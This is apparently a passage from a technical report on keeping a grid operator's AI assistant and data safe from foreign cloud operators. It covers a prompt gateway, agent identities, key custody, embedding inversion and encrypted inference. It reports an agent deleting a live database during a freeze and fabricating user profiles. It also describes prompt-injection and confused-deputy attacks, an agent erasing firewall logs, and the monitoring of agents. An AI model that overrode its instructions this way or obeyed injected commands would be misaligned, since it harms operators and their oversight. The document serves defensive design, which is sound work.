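After that, the company gives its programs and AI agents their own identities, sends all model traffic through a gateway it runs itself, limits what agents may do, and sets rules for the operator's engineers. The order matters because a gateway that relies on foreign tokens or rules protects very little.

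### Sign-in, policy and logs

An identity provider checks a person's password or security key and issues a signed token that other systems accept. The grid operator runs this service in its own building and keeps the signing key there. It sets the document store and every other home system to reject tokens issued anywhere else.

The foreign cloud console can also accept the home tokens, an arrangement called federation. Staff sign in through the home system, and the grid operator can remove a departing employee's access in one place. But federation only controls people who use the normal sign-in. The cloud company runs the console, so it can create another administrator account or let its own engineers in by a different route. The grid operator should assume that the cloud company always controls the rented servers, and ensure that this control gives no access to home systems.

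The policy decision point runs next to the identity provider and needs little computing power. The busiest hour brings 24,000 requests, or about 6.7 a second. Even ten access decisions per request would make 67 a second, which an ordinary server can handle. Reliability is harder to provide. Nobody can work if the decision point fails, so the company needs a second copy at another home site and staff on call for both.

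Gateways could reuse earlier access decisions during a short outage, but relying on old decisions is dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent keeps calling account functions under the outdated permission. A reasonable compromise is to reuse decisions for a few minutes for routine material, but never for sensitive documents.

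The audit log should accept new entries but not changes to old ones. Each entry can include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so that deleting an earlier entry leaves a mismatch. Agents in particular should not be able to edit the log. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

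The grid operator should also import the cloud company's logs and compare them with its own. A console session with no matching sign-in at home would need an explanation. The comparison won't reveal memory that the cloud company copied under a secret order and never logged, but the home log does show everything the operator sent abroad, and therefore the most that an order could have disclosed. That makes the log itself sensitive, so it is better to keep document numbers and hashes long term and delete full prompts after a short period.

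### Identities for programs and agents

Programs as well as people use an AI system. The assistant calls the search service, the search service calls the document store, and agents call other software. In many organisations these programs share one key that nobody has changed for years. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that monitoring tools may not detect anything unusual when an attacker uses a stolen key.

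Alternatively, each program can have its own identity. When a service starts, it creates a private key and asks the company's own certificate authority for a certificate, a signed document linking the matching public key to the service's name. Before issuing it, the authority checks that the request comes from the expected machine and software. The certificate might last an hour before the service needs a new one. When two services connect, each proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. This two-way check is called mutual TLS, and Deutsche Telekom's *A Secure Framework for Artificial Intelligence* treats it as the foundation for communication between agents.

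*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025), a survey, extends the idea to models. Each model has a cryptographic identity, and every call between users, models and tools requires authentication. The survey also discusses reputation scores based on a model's past outputs and its compliance with policy. A good score is weak evidence that a model has not been changed under an alteration order, since the model can change overnight, or for one customer only.

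An agent also needs to carry the identity of the person it is working for. Otherwise, it can become a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with few rights uses to do things they are not allowed to do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and these actions look legitimate in the audit log. To prevent this, the system should allow only actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take. If an engineer may not read personnel files, an agent working for that engineer cannot read them either, even if its own rights would allow it.

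Short-lived keys protect well against thieves but poorly against the cloud company, which can copy each new key from the memory of an unprotected server. Hardware attestation can reduce this risk, but a simpler precaution is to give the rented servers no credentials for home systems. The gateway at home opens every connection and exchanges only text with the servers. The software that runs the agent and holds its credentials also runs at home, so only the model is on the rented GPUs.

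### A gateway for all model traffic

The gateway is a policy enforcement point for prompts. It decrypts each request, queries the decision point for authorization, removes material that must not leave, chooses a model, and checks the answer before returning it. Because the gateway handles all prompts and answers in plaintext, renting it from a foreign provider would again expose the company's data to a foreign operator, all at a single point.

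The gateway's most important rule is that every document in the collection must have a label specifying where it may go: anywhere, to the rented GPUs only, or nowhere outside the company. An unlabelled document stays inside the company. The gateway can also filter fields within a document, deleting phone numbers and coordinates and replacing the names of people and substations with placeholders that it turns back into names when the answer arrives. Labels are more reliable than filtering because a filter will miss some names, and an expert may recognise a substation from its equipment even without its name.

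The gateway has to make these decisions with ordinary program code, such as a check against a list of permitted document numbers, because an attacker could persuade a language model to reveal documents it should withhold. Guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts decision and enforcement points outside the model and bars the model from authenticating anyone, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024). Under the guidance, designers should assume that attacks on the model can always succeed.

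These controls don't help if staff bypass the gateway. A digital-platform lead at a national ministry, interviewed by Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, reported that 94% of the organisation's staff use generative AI every day while its policies are still being written. The grid operator therefore blocks connections from office machines to outside AI services, and it has to make the approved assistant good enough that staff will use it.

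Operators sell controls of this kind themselves. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, published in March 2026, announced "Zero Trust for AI", with a workshop that covers 700 security controls. The guidance applies the usual zero-trust principles to agents, and much of it suits a gateway under home control. But it doesn't address an order to Microsoft, so a customer who follows it using only Microsoft's identity and monitoring services is still exposed to such an order.

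### When an authenticated agent is misled

A valid identity shows which agent is making a request, but the agent may be acting on somebody else's instructions. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in an email, a web page or a supplier's manual, and a model that reads it may follow it.

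One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that the company fixed in June 2025. According to the newsletter of Secorvo (2025), a German security consultancy, opening an email with a hidden prompt was enough to make Copilot follow the attacker's instructions and send the results to outside links. Copilot had legitimate access to the data, so it would have passed an identity check.

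Filters catch only some attacks of this kind, and the BSI says there is "no single bullet proof solution", as quoted in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. Designers therefore try to limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds. *Analyzing secure AI design principles*, from the security firm NCC Group, recommends that the functions available to a model depend on the data it has just read. In the firm's "gatekeeper" design, one model interacts with the user and can call functions, while a second model reads untrusted text and has no sensitive functions. Ordinary code passes tasks between them. If a supplier's manual contains a hidden command, the model that reads it cannot call a sensitive function. The code must still treat that model's summary as untrusted, since it could pass on the command.

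The grid operator allows its engineers' assistant to use three named tools: searching documents, reading the maintenance register and drafting a work order. The gateway refuses every other call. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that least privilege and "complete mediation", a check on every access, suit agents as well as they have suited older software.

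Consequential actions also need a person's approval, and the software has to enforce that requirement. In July 2025, an entrepreneur told an AI agent from Replit, a software company, not to touch his live database during a change freeze. The agent deleted the database anyway and filled it with 4,000 invented user profiles, as Secorvo recounts. The written instruction did not stop the agent because it still had permission to delete. In the grid operator's system, the agent can only draft a work order. A supervisor sees the exact text and files it with their own credentials.

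The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out an agent that reads switching manuals. The grid operator departs from it by letting the assistant read some sensitive documents, but follows it more closely on actions, since the worst a misled assistant can do is produce a bad draft.

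A newer proposal watches what the agent does after it has received its permissions. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system called AEGIS for agents on high-performance computers, the shared clusters that scientists use for large calculations. They call the method behavioural attestation. It checks an agent's actions, unlike hardware attestation, which concerns the software on a machine. It works as follows:

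1. The site writes a profile for each task. It lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send.
2. A monitor in the operating system records when the agent opens a file, starts a program or makes a connection.
3. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for agents that pass data to each other through shared files.
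4. If the agent breaks a rule, the system slows it down, cuts its access to storage, pauses it, or stops it and revokes its credentials, depending on how serious the violation is.

AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in tests on a real server, where each was run three times, typically after half a second. It raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. In a simulated comparison, conventional leak prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks. Detection depended heavily on the choice of rules, and a profile that listed only file paths caught none.

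These tests were small and used attacks that the team built itself. AEGIS also reacts only after data has started to leave, and 50 to 519 bytes got out before it raised the alarm. Losing that much of a document collection matters little, but a modern encryption key is only 32 bytes long. An agent that can read keys therefore needs a barrier that stops the first message.

The paper's description of the escape route matters more for foreign hosting than the test scores. A hijacked agent can put stolen data into the prompts it sends to its model, over an encrypted connection that the site has approved. If a foreign company runs the model, the data goes straight to that company. The grid operator's gateway can read these prompts because it sits before the encryption. AEGIS assumes that the defender controls the cluster's management software and that nobody has compromised the model provider.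 It could therefore protect the agent software at home, but on rented servers the cloud company could alter the monitor.

### The German-French design principles

The joint paper by the BSI and ANSSI addresses similar issues through six principles for the application level of an AI system. It prescribes no particular technology, so each organisation has to work out what the principles require in its own case. ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates the paper to 11 August 2025, and the agency posted it again in May 2026. In *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a presentation for the BSI, Kühn (2025) explains that each principle comes with risk scenarios and countermeasures. The table applies the principles to the grid operator.

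| Principle | What it demands here | If the foreign operator is compelled |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Every person, service and agent proves its identity and gets only the rights its task needs | Still protects home systems, provided the company signs the tokens and makes the decisions. Does not bind the operator on its own machines |
| Input and output restrictions | The gateway filters what enters the model and treats its answers as untrusted | Withheld documents stay secret. The operator can read whatever passes, and filters may not notice a plausible but false answer |
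| Sandboxing | Agents and tools run in closed environments, with users and tasks kept apart | Works at home. On rented servers it keeps out other customers but not the operator |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | The company records requests and actions, reports anomalies and can stop an agent | Shows what left the company, but not what the operator did with it. The company can stop sending more |
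| Threat intelligence | Current knowledge of attacks feeds into the rules | Helps with published flaws. A secret order will not appear in threat reports |
| Awareness | Staff know how models fail and which questions to keep out of them | Reduces what the operator receives. Staff cannot detect an order |

In June 2025, a sandboxing flaw in an AI connection service at Asana, a maker of project-management software, let customers reach other customers' data. The company took the service offline until 17 June, according to Secorvo.

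Across all six principles, withholding a token, a document or a tool still provides protection after the operator receives an order, but checks that run on the operator's machines or depend on its honesty do not. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) quotes the paper's caution that "residual risks may remain" even for organisations that follow every principle.

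### The operator's engineers as users

Cloud companies' engineers sometimes need to get into a customer's system, for instance to find out why a GPU server keeps crashing. Zero trust suggests treating them like any other user, with no permanent rights. At the grid operator, a support visit would go like this:

1. The engineer requests access to one server for one stated purpose, and says which country they will work from.
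2. A named employee of the grid operator approves or refuses.
3. The home identity provider issues a credential that works for that server and expires after, say, two hours.
4. The engineer connects through a relay in the grid operator's building. It records every command and its result, and can cut the connection.
5. A home administrator who knows the system watches, and can ask what a command is for before it runs.
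6. The credential expires, and the recording goes into the home log.

These rules cover only the part of the server that the customer administers. They control routine support but do not stop the cloud company from using the host software underneath.

Step 5 exists because of the "digital escorts" who supervised Microsoft's foreign engineers at the US Defense Department. Microsoft introduced them about ten years ago because the department required citizens or permanent residents to handle its sensitive data. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that a foreign engineer would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall or reviewing logs, and the escort would copy the engineer's commands and paste them into the government system.

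The arrangement satisfied the rule on who could directly access the system. But many escorts could not judge the commands they were pasting, so in practice the people the rule was meant to keep out were choosing the commands. The risk was greater because the engineers were in China, where experts told ProPublica they could hardly have refused a direct request from the security services.

The customer also seems not to have understood the arrangement. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement, but the security plan ProPublica obtained did not mention China or foreign engineers. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that the plan omitted the fact that some escorts worked for outside contractors. A home organisation should therefore ask in writing where support staff are, who employs them and who types the commands.

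Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Pentagon's cloud within days of the first report. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned all its cloud vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required vendors to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers, as ProPublica reported. The record is the more useful change for other customers because it lets a competent person check the work later. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts or bring in engineers from other foreign countries. It confirmed using a similar arrangement in a cloud for civilian government agencies.

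Human approval of AI agents can fail in the same way. A supervisor who approves forty drafts an hour, or who doesn't understand switching procedures, adds little more than a name to the log. The grid operator should assign approvals to people who could have written the order themselves, and should limit the number each person handles so that they have time to read each draft.

### One engineer's query, check by check

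Suppose an engineer asks the assistant: "In what order do I isolate transformer 2 at Lindenau, and has Weber's crew repaired the disconnector that jammed in March?" Lindenau is an invented substation. The request passes through these steps, all on the company's own machines except for the model's work in step 7:

1. **Person and device.** The gateway checks the engineer's home-issued token and confirms that the laptop has its security updates.
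2. **Assistant.** The assistant presents its one-hour certificate. The decision point allows only what both the assistant and this engineer may do.
3. **Search.** The search service finds eight relevant passages. The engineer has no right to read one of them, from a security investigation, so seven remain.
4. **Labels.** Two passages contain settings for the relays that protect the grid from faults. Their label forbids them to leave the company, so five remain.
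5. **Hidden instructions.** A scanner finds a sentence in a supplier's letter that tells AI systems to add a web link to their answers. The gateway drops the letter and alerts the security team. Four passages remain.
6. **Fields.** The gateway replaces the names of the substation, the transformer and the crew with placeholders, in both the question and the passages.
7. **Destination.** Policy allows switching questions to go to the open-weight model on the rented GPUs, but not to the hosted model. The gateway opens an encrypted connection and sends the text under its own identity.
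8. **Answer.** The gateway rejects any outside links and any call to a tool that isn't on the list. It restores the names and adds links to the switching manual and to the two withheld passages, which the engineer can open at home.
9. **Action.** The model suggests a work order for the disconnector. The assistant saves a draft, and a supervisor decides whether to file it.
10. **Log.** The home log records the engineer, the document numbers, each decision and a hash of the text that left.

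The question reaches the cloud company as "In what order do I isolate transformer A at site A, and has crew A repaired the disconnector that jammed in March?" The table compares what the foreign side receives with what it could get in the original setup.

| Item | As first built | Through the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's identity | Name, device and sign-in time | The gateway's identity and network address |
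| Question | Full text | Text with placeholders |
| Passages | All eight, with names | Four, with placeholders |
| Access to the document store | A token that the foreign sign-in service could issue | None |
| Answer | Full text | Text with placeholders |

The cloud company can still read four passages about how a substation works. If the gateway always called Lindenau "site A", somebody could collect months of prompts about site A and probably work out which substation it was. The gateway therefore assigns new placeholders for each query. This makes prompts about the same substation harder to link, but does not prevent it when the passages describe unusual equipment.

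A compelled operator could also change the model's answer. If the answer listed the switching steps in the wrong order, it would still pass every check in step 8, because it would contain no forbidden link or tool call. The grid operator therefore lets engineers use the assistant to find the right page of the switching manual, but requires them to carry out the switching from the manual itself.

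## Encrypting data and keeping the keys at home

The gateway controls what leaves the grid operator's building, but the foreign company can read whatever gets through. Encryption can prevent this for some data. How well it works depends on who physically and legally holds the decryption keys (key custody) and on whether the foreign company has to read the data to do its job.

Encryption in transit protects data while it travels over a network, and encryption at rest protects it on a disk. Both add little overhead, and nearly every cloud service includes them. Encryption in use, which protects data while a program works on it, is much harder, because an ordinary processor needs the plaintext in memory.

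As Chavez points out, an operator that holds neither the key nor the plaintext can hand over only encrypted files in response to an order. The law firm CMS thinks the operator probably would not have to hand over even those, because it could not tell which files the order covers and a demand for all of them would presumably be disproportionate. This is CMS's own inference, and a home organisation should not rely on it.

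### Four ways to hold the keys

Cloud services usually encrypt in layers. A data key encrypts the file, and a root key encrypts ("wraps") the data key. To open the file, the service gets the data key unwrapped, then decrypts the file on its own machines. Whoever controls the root key therefore controls access to every file whose data key it wraps, but anyone who obtains an unwrapped data key can read the file it encrypts without the root key.

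By default, the operator creates and keeps the root keys. Encryption then protects the data if a disk is stolen, but not against a legal order served on the operator. In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant in a fraud investigation in Guam, and the company handed over recovery keys for three laptops protected by BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*, Microsoft receives about 20 such requests a year and often cannot help because the user never stored the key with the company.

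Many operators also let customers supply their own root keys and store them in the operator's key service. The customer can set rules for a key and withdraw it, but the operator's systems still hold it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, warns that an American provider's duty to hand over data under section 702 may also cover the keys needed to read it.

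Even when Microsoft 365 customers use their own root keys, Microsoft keeps a key that can unlock their data. Microsoft's *Learn about the availability key for Customer Key* explains that the service wraps an intermediate key three times, once with each of the customer's two root keys and once with an "availability key" that Microsoft holds. Any one of the three can unwrap it. The availability key lets customers recover their data if they lose their own keys, and only Microsoft's software can use it, not its staff. This protects well against a dishonest employee but poorly against an order to Microsoft, which could use the same software to comply.

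With an external key manager, the root key stays on the home organisation's own hardware. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers this, and AWS's *External key stores* describes the process. In outline, opening a file works like this:

1. The storage service asks AWS's key service to unwrap a data key.
2. The key service forwards the request to a proxy, a program that the customer runs.
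3. The proxy checks the request against the customer's rules and passes it to the key manager, which removes the outer layer of encryption.
4. AWS removes an inner layer with a key of its own, and the storage service decrypts the file.

The customer can log every request and disconnect the key manager at any time. But the operator still gets the data key and the plaintext whenever the service reads a file. AWS advises most customers against this arrangement because every read then depends on the customer's hardware and network.

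The remaining option is to encrypt data before uploading it, so that the operator never receives a usable key. An organisation can do this with its own software. Microsoft sells a variant for office documents. The program on the user's computer encrypts each document with two keys, one from the customer and one from Microsoft, and a reader needs both to open it.

### One disclosure order, four results

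Suppose the grid operator keeps a backup of its document store in the foreign cloud, and the cloud company receives a secret order to hand it over. The table shows what happens under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can decrypt the backup | Whether the grid operator learns of it | What revoking the key does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-managed keys | The cloud company | No | Nothing, because the grid operator has no key to revoke |
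| Customer keys in the operator's key service | The cloud company, with the key it stores or a reserve key | Only if the operator's logs show it | Stops normal access, but a reserve key may still work |
| External key manager at home | The cloud company, as long as the key manager answers | It sees requests for keys, but perhaps not the true reason | Stops access once cached data keys expire. Plaintext already copied is lost |
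| Encryption before upload | Only the grid operator | Perhaps never | The cloud company has no access to revoke. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable |

In Microsoft 365, users' requests fail once the customer revokes both of its keys. But the mail system's internal processes can still fall back on the availability key until the customer deletes it. These processes include eDiscovery, which finds and exports material for legal cases. The customer can delete the availability key when it leaves the service, so complete revocation in practice means giving up the service. Microsoft logs some uses of the availability key where customers can see them, but says automated background processing, including eDiscovery, produces no such logs.

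Google comes closest to telling the customer about a legal order. Its cloud can attach a reason to each request for a key, and customers can approve or deny requests by reason. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* includes a code for access in response to a legal request. With some partners, the external key manager alone enforces the customer's rules, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. But Google supplies the reason, and a secrecy order might forbid it to give the real one. Google's list of reasons also has codes for requests with no reason available and for internal technical faults, and Google recommends allowing requests with the fault code to avoid outages.

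An external key manager suits a backup better than a busy AI service. Hardly anyone reads a backup, so the grid operator can leave the key disconnected between restore tests and treat any unexpected request for it as a warning. An AI service reads its files all day, so an improper request would be hard to notice.

Under all four arrangements, the order also produces metadata: the account holder, network addresses, file sizes and upload times. File names are readable too, unless the home software encrypts them. A burst of uploads after a storm could suggest how badly it damaged the grid.

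The EDPB accepts encryption before upload as effective protection for stored personal data if the exporter, or someone it trusts in a suitable jurisdiction, has sole control of the keys. The encryption must also last as long as the data needs to stay secret, because a government may collect the ciphertext and store it until it can break the encryption. Substation drawings, for example, can stay accurate for decades, so their encryption may need to last that long.

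A customer that holds its own key may lose it, and unless the operator has a reserve key, the data is then gone for good. Some products also prevent the customer from decrypting data without the operator. AWS adds an inner layer of encryption, so nobody can decrypt the data outside AWS, even with the external key, and Microsoft's two-key documents need Microsoft's key as well as the customer's. After a cut-off order, the grid operator could hold all its own keys and still be unable to read its backup, so it encrypts the backup with its own software.

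### Why a language model needs plaintext

A backup stored abroad can stay encrypted because nobody there has to read it. A machine that runs a language model normally needs the readable text of a prompt, because the model splits that text into tokens and calculates with numbers that stand for each one.

Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* lists services that cannot work with documents encrypted with two keys, including search indexing, eDiscovery and the Copilot assistant. Microsoft suggests the method for the most sensitive 5% or so of an organisation's data. At the grid operator, that 5% would include many of the documents engineers most want to ask about.

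The EDPB reached a similar conclusion about personal data in its Recommendations 01/2020. In Schrems II (2020), the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that organisations sending personal data abroad under standard contracts must make up for gaps in the protection that foreign law gives. The Board examined which technical measures could do this in typical cases. In the sixth case, a cloud provider needs plaintext to perform its task and is in a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access that apply to the transfer in practice. The EDPB was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for this case. Encryption in transit and at rest, even combined, is not enough if the provider has the keys. The Board said the same about giving companies abroad, such as others in the same corporate group, remote access to readable data. It did not rule out that new technology might one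 day remove the need for plaintext.

An ordinary hosted model exactly matches the technical part of this case, but whether the legal part applies is open to argument. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the draft's standard might be "completely impossible to meet", because even end-to-end encrypted services need some readable metadata to deliver a message. The final version, which the Board adopted in June 2021, lets organisations consider the importer's practical experience with orders, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2021). A company that has never had to hand over such data can therefore cite its record, though that record is hard to check for secret intelligence orders.

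Transfers to the United States have since become legally easier, because the EU–US Data Privacy Framework allows personal data to go to participating American companies without the extra measures that standard contracts require. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in 2025, and an appeal is pending. Chavez notes that its American safeguards rest on an executive order, which a later president could repeal. The Board had pointed out that the GDPR's general security rules may require the same technical measures even where such a framework exists. Swiss regulators have since made encryption a condition for some public-sector data. The framework and the recommendations cover the grid operator's technical documents only where those documents name people, but the reasoning about keys and plaintext applies to all of them.

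### What embeddings, caches and logs reveal

A company might hope to keep its documents at home and store only their embeddings in a foreign vector database. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests how much text an attacker can recover after stealing some embeddings, if the attacker can also send their own texts to the same embedding service.

The attack uses two trained models. One guesses the text from the stolen embedding. The other embeds that guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the wording, repeating this up to five times. Elaasar and Lopes trained the models on about 8.8 million short web passages. Training them for OpenAI's embedding service took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which any intelligence agency could afford. They then tested the attack on 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the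 share recovered word for word, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health prompts may have been easier because many use stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". In 2023 the method's inventors recovered 92% of 32-token texts under their best settings, but they used different data, so the figures are not comparable. Passages in a document collection are usually much longer than 80 characters, so exact recovery is probably rarer for them. But an attacker doesn't need the exact wording, and even where the new test failed to match the text, the reconstructions were generally close in meaning. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names and numbers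 survived, which would matter most for a grid.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes another attack, Zero2Text, that needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, only the ability to query the embedding model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, reports that an attack adapted to one field recovers that field's technical terms and rare words more accurately. Such words include relay types and substation names.

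Defences are less developed. Adding random noise to embeddings makes them harder to reverse, but it also distorts the meaning that search relies on. Some designers instead multiply every embedding v by a secret positive number s. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by dividing each vector by its own length:

s·v ÷ |s·v| = v ÷ |v|

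The secret number cancels out, so the grid operator keeps its embeddings at home. It also runs the embedding model there, because a foreign embedding service would receive every passage in plaintext.

Using a hosted model leaves other copies of the data. While it writes an answer, a model stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a "key-value cache" (these are not encryption keys). Some services keep these results for a while to speed up repeated prompts. Services that give an assistant a lasting memory normally store that memory in plaintext too. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the master keys with the user and decrypting the memory only inside protected hardware.

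Logs are usually the larger store. Model companies often keep prompts for some weeks to look for abuse. If 5% of the grid operator's 200,000 daily requests went to the hosted model and the company kept them for 30 days, an order on any given day would reach

200,000 × 0.05 × 30 = 300,000 prompts.

A contract without retention reduces that number to almost nothing. It does not stop a later order from requiring the company to start recording.

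### Sending less

Even if the model has to read whatever it receives, the home organisation can reduce what it sends. The gateway already replaces names with placeholders, a form of pseudonymisation that the EDPB accepts as effective under strict conditions. The table that links placeholders to names must stay with the exporter or someone it trusts in a suitable jurisdiction, and the exporter must have checked that foreign authorities could not identify anyone by combining the text with other information they are likely to have. The EDPB prefers a lookup table to encrypting the names because a random placeholder has no mathematical link to the name it replaces.

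The check on other information is the hard part. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot whether a planned power cut will affect a dialysis machine at home, and the prompt mentions the village and the customer's solar panels. The village has 400 customers. If one in ten has solar panels, one in fifty depends on a medical device and the two are unrelated, the expected number of customers with both is

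400 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.8.

The prompt contains no name, but its details probably fit only one household. Timing can also identify people. The CDN operator knows which network address contacted the chatbot at a given second, the cloud company knows which prompt arrived just afterwards, and one government can give orders to both companies.

Making the facts vaguer helps more than adding placeholders. For this question, the model needs only the fact that a customer with medical priority is asking about a planned outage. The gateway at home can look up the address and outage times and insert them into the model's reply, and it can do the same with the amounts on a bill. This works for common questions with predictable answers, but badly for long complaints in the customer's own words, where masking software misses details and removing too much leaves the model without enough information to help.

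Because retrieval stays at home, each question sends only a few passages abroad, but they add up. Suppose engineers ask 500 questions a day, each sends four passages, and the collection has 50,000. After 50 days the company has sent 100,000 passages, many of them more than once. If every passage were equally likely each time, the share of the collection that had left the company would be

1 − e^(−100,000 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 86%.

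Real questions concentrate on popular documents, so the true share would be lower. That share can be measured from the home log, and the gateway can stop sending passages from a manual once a set fraction of that manual has gone abroad.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would let a client use a model without revealing the prompt to the server's operator. The client encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. The server calculates on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer that only the client can read. If the operator were ordered to hand over the data, it would again have only ciphertext to provide.

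Homomorphic encryption is slow for language models because the scheme that most of these systems use can only add, multiply and reorder encrypted numbers. The server has to approximate the other functions the models need, such as exponentials and division, with long polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further calculation, and restoring that capacity takes a slow step called bootstrapping.

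Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. Processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, about a short paragraph, and predicting the next token took 366 seconds, down from 1,652 seconds with an earlier method. The polynomials alone barely reduced the model's accuracy. Fan and colleagues give no overall accuracy figure for the fully encrypted version, though it predicted the expected next token in all three repetitions of a small test.

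Writing an answer takes far longer, because the model repeats the calculation for each new token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole process on the server, so that the client could stay offline until the answer was ready. They used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters. On one H100 the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each further token 544 seconds. At that rate, an average chatbot answer of 500 tokens would take

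4,630 + 500 × 544 = 276,630 seconds,

or a little over three days. Serving the grid operator's busiest hour, with 3,333 tokens a second, would need about 1.8 million such GPUs.

Encrypted text generation is improving fairly quickly, but it started out very slow. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that functions such as exponentials and division took up more than 70% of the generation time. Moving some of these steps to a different encryption scheme made generation 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than the best previous system. Fan and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model processed a 4,096-token prompt in 85 seconds on eight GPUs when only the last 128 tokens were encrypted. This approach would suit a secret question about public documents, such as equipment standards, but a chatbot needs speeds many thousands of times higher.

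These systems also rely on the server to follow the protocol. They hide the prompt from a curious operator, but an operator under an alteration order could run a different calculation and return a wrong answer. An EU company could instead split the data between operators in several countries, none of which can read its own part. The EDPB accepts this if the authorities in those countries do not work together to combine the parts. For language models, splitting the data requires constant traffic between the operators, and the company would have to judge how closely the governments cooperate.

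### The grid operator's documents and customer records

For now, the grid operator encrypts stored data and sends as little plaintext as it can to the models. The table lists its choices.

| Data | Where it is stored, and who holds the key | What a foreign-run model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Switching manuals and maintenance reports | At home, with home keys | Selected passages with placeholders, on the rented GPUs only |
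| Relay settings and security investigations | At home, with home keys | Nothing |
| Embeddings | At home, with home keys | Nothing |
| Backup of the document store | Foreign cloud, encrypted before upload | Nothing |
| Customer records | At home, with home keys | General facts needed for the question, without names, addresses or account numbers |
| Fine-tuned weights | Rented GPU servers, with an external key manager at home | The weights themselves, in plaintext while the model runs |

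The external key manager does little to protect the weights while the servers are running, because the cloud company's machines then hold them in plaintext. It is more useful at the end of the contract, when the grid operator can disconnect the key and make the copies left on the cloud company's disks unreadable. Disconnecting the key does not affect a copy taken from memory.

The backup key needs the most care, because no supplier can restore it. The grid operator keeps it in key managers at two home sites. It also splits an offline copy into five parts and gives each part to a different employee. Any three parts are enough to rebuild the key. Twice a year, staff who did not set up the system rebuild the key from three parts and restore a sample of documents on a machine with no connection to the foreign cloud.

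## Content delivery networks and edge devices

The grid operator keeps its documents, keys and gateway at home, but it still depends on foreign companies for its CDN and the software on its edge devices. Customers' questions reach the gateway through the CDN, which decrypts them on the way. The grid operator owns the edge devices in its substations, but they run whatever software their foreign vendor has signed.

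### One chatbot question, from browser to model

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot: "Will the power be off at 14 Mill Lane on Thursday? I have a dialysis machine at home." The question travels as follows:

1. The browser looks up the chatbot's web address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. The answer points to a nearby CDN server.
2. The browser and the CDN server set up a TLS connection, the encryption that a browser's padlock indicates. The server uses the private key of the site's certificate to prove that it may answer for the address. Both sides then calculate session keys, which encrypt everything that follows.
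3. The CDN server decrypts the question. The customer's encrypted connection ends here.
4. The server searches the text for known attacks, estimates whether the sender is a person or a program, and checks whether it has a stored response.
5. It encrypts the question again and forwards it over a second connection to the gateway in the grid operator's building.
6. The gateway sends the model a general version of the question, without the address, over a third connection.
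7. The gateway fills in the address and times, and the reply returns through the CDN server, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the customer.

Cloudflare (2025), an American company with one of the largest CDNs, describes the same order in its own network. The connection ends at Cloudflare's edge, the customer's filter rules run next, and then the server looks in its cache or contacts the customer's site.

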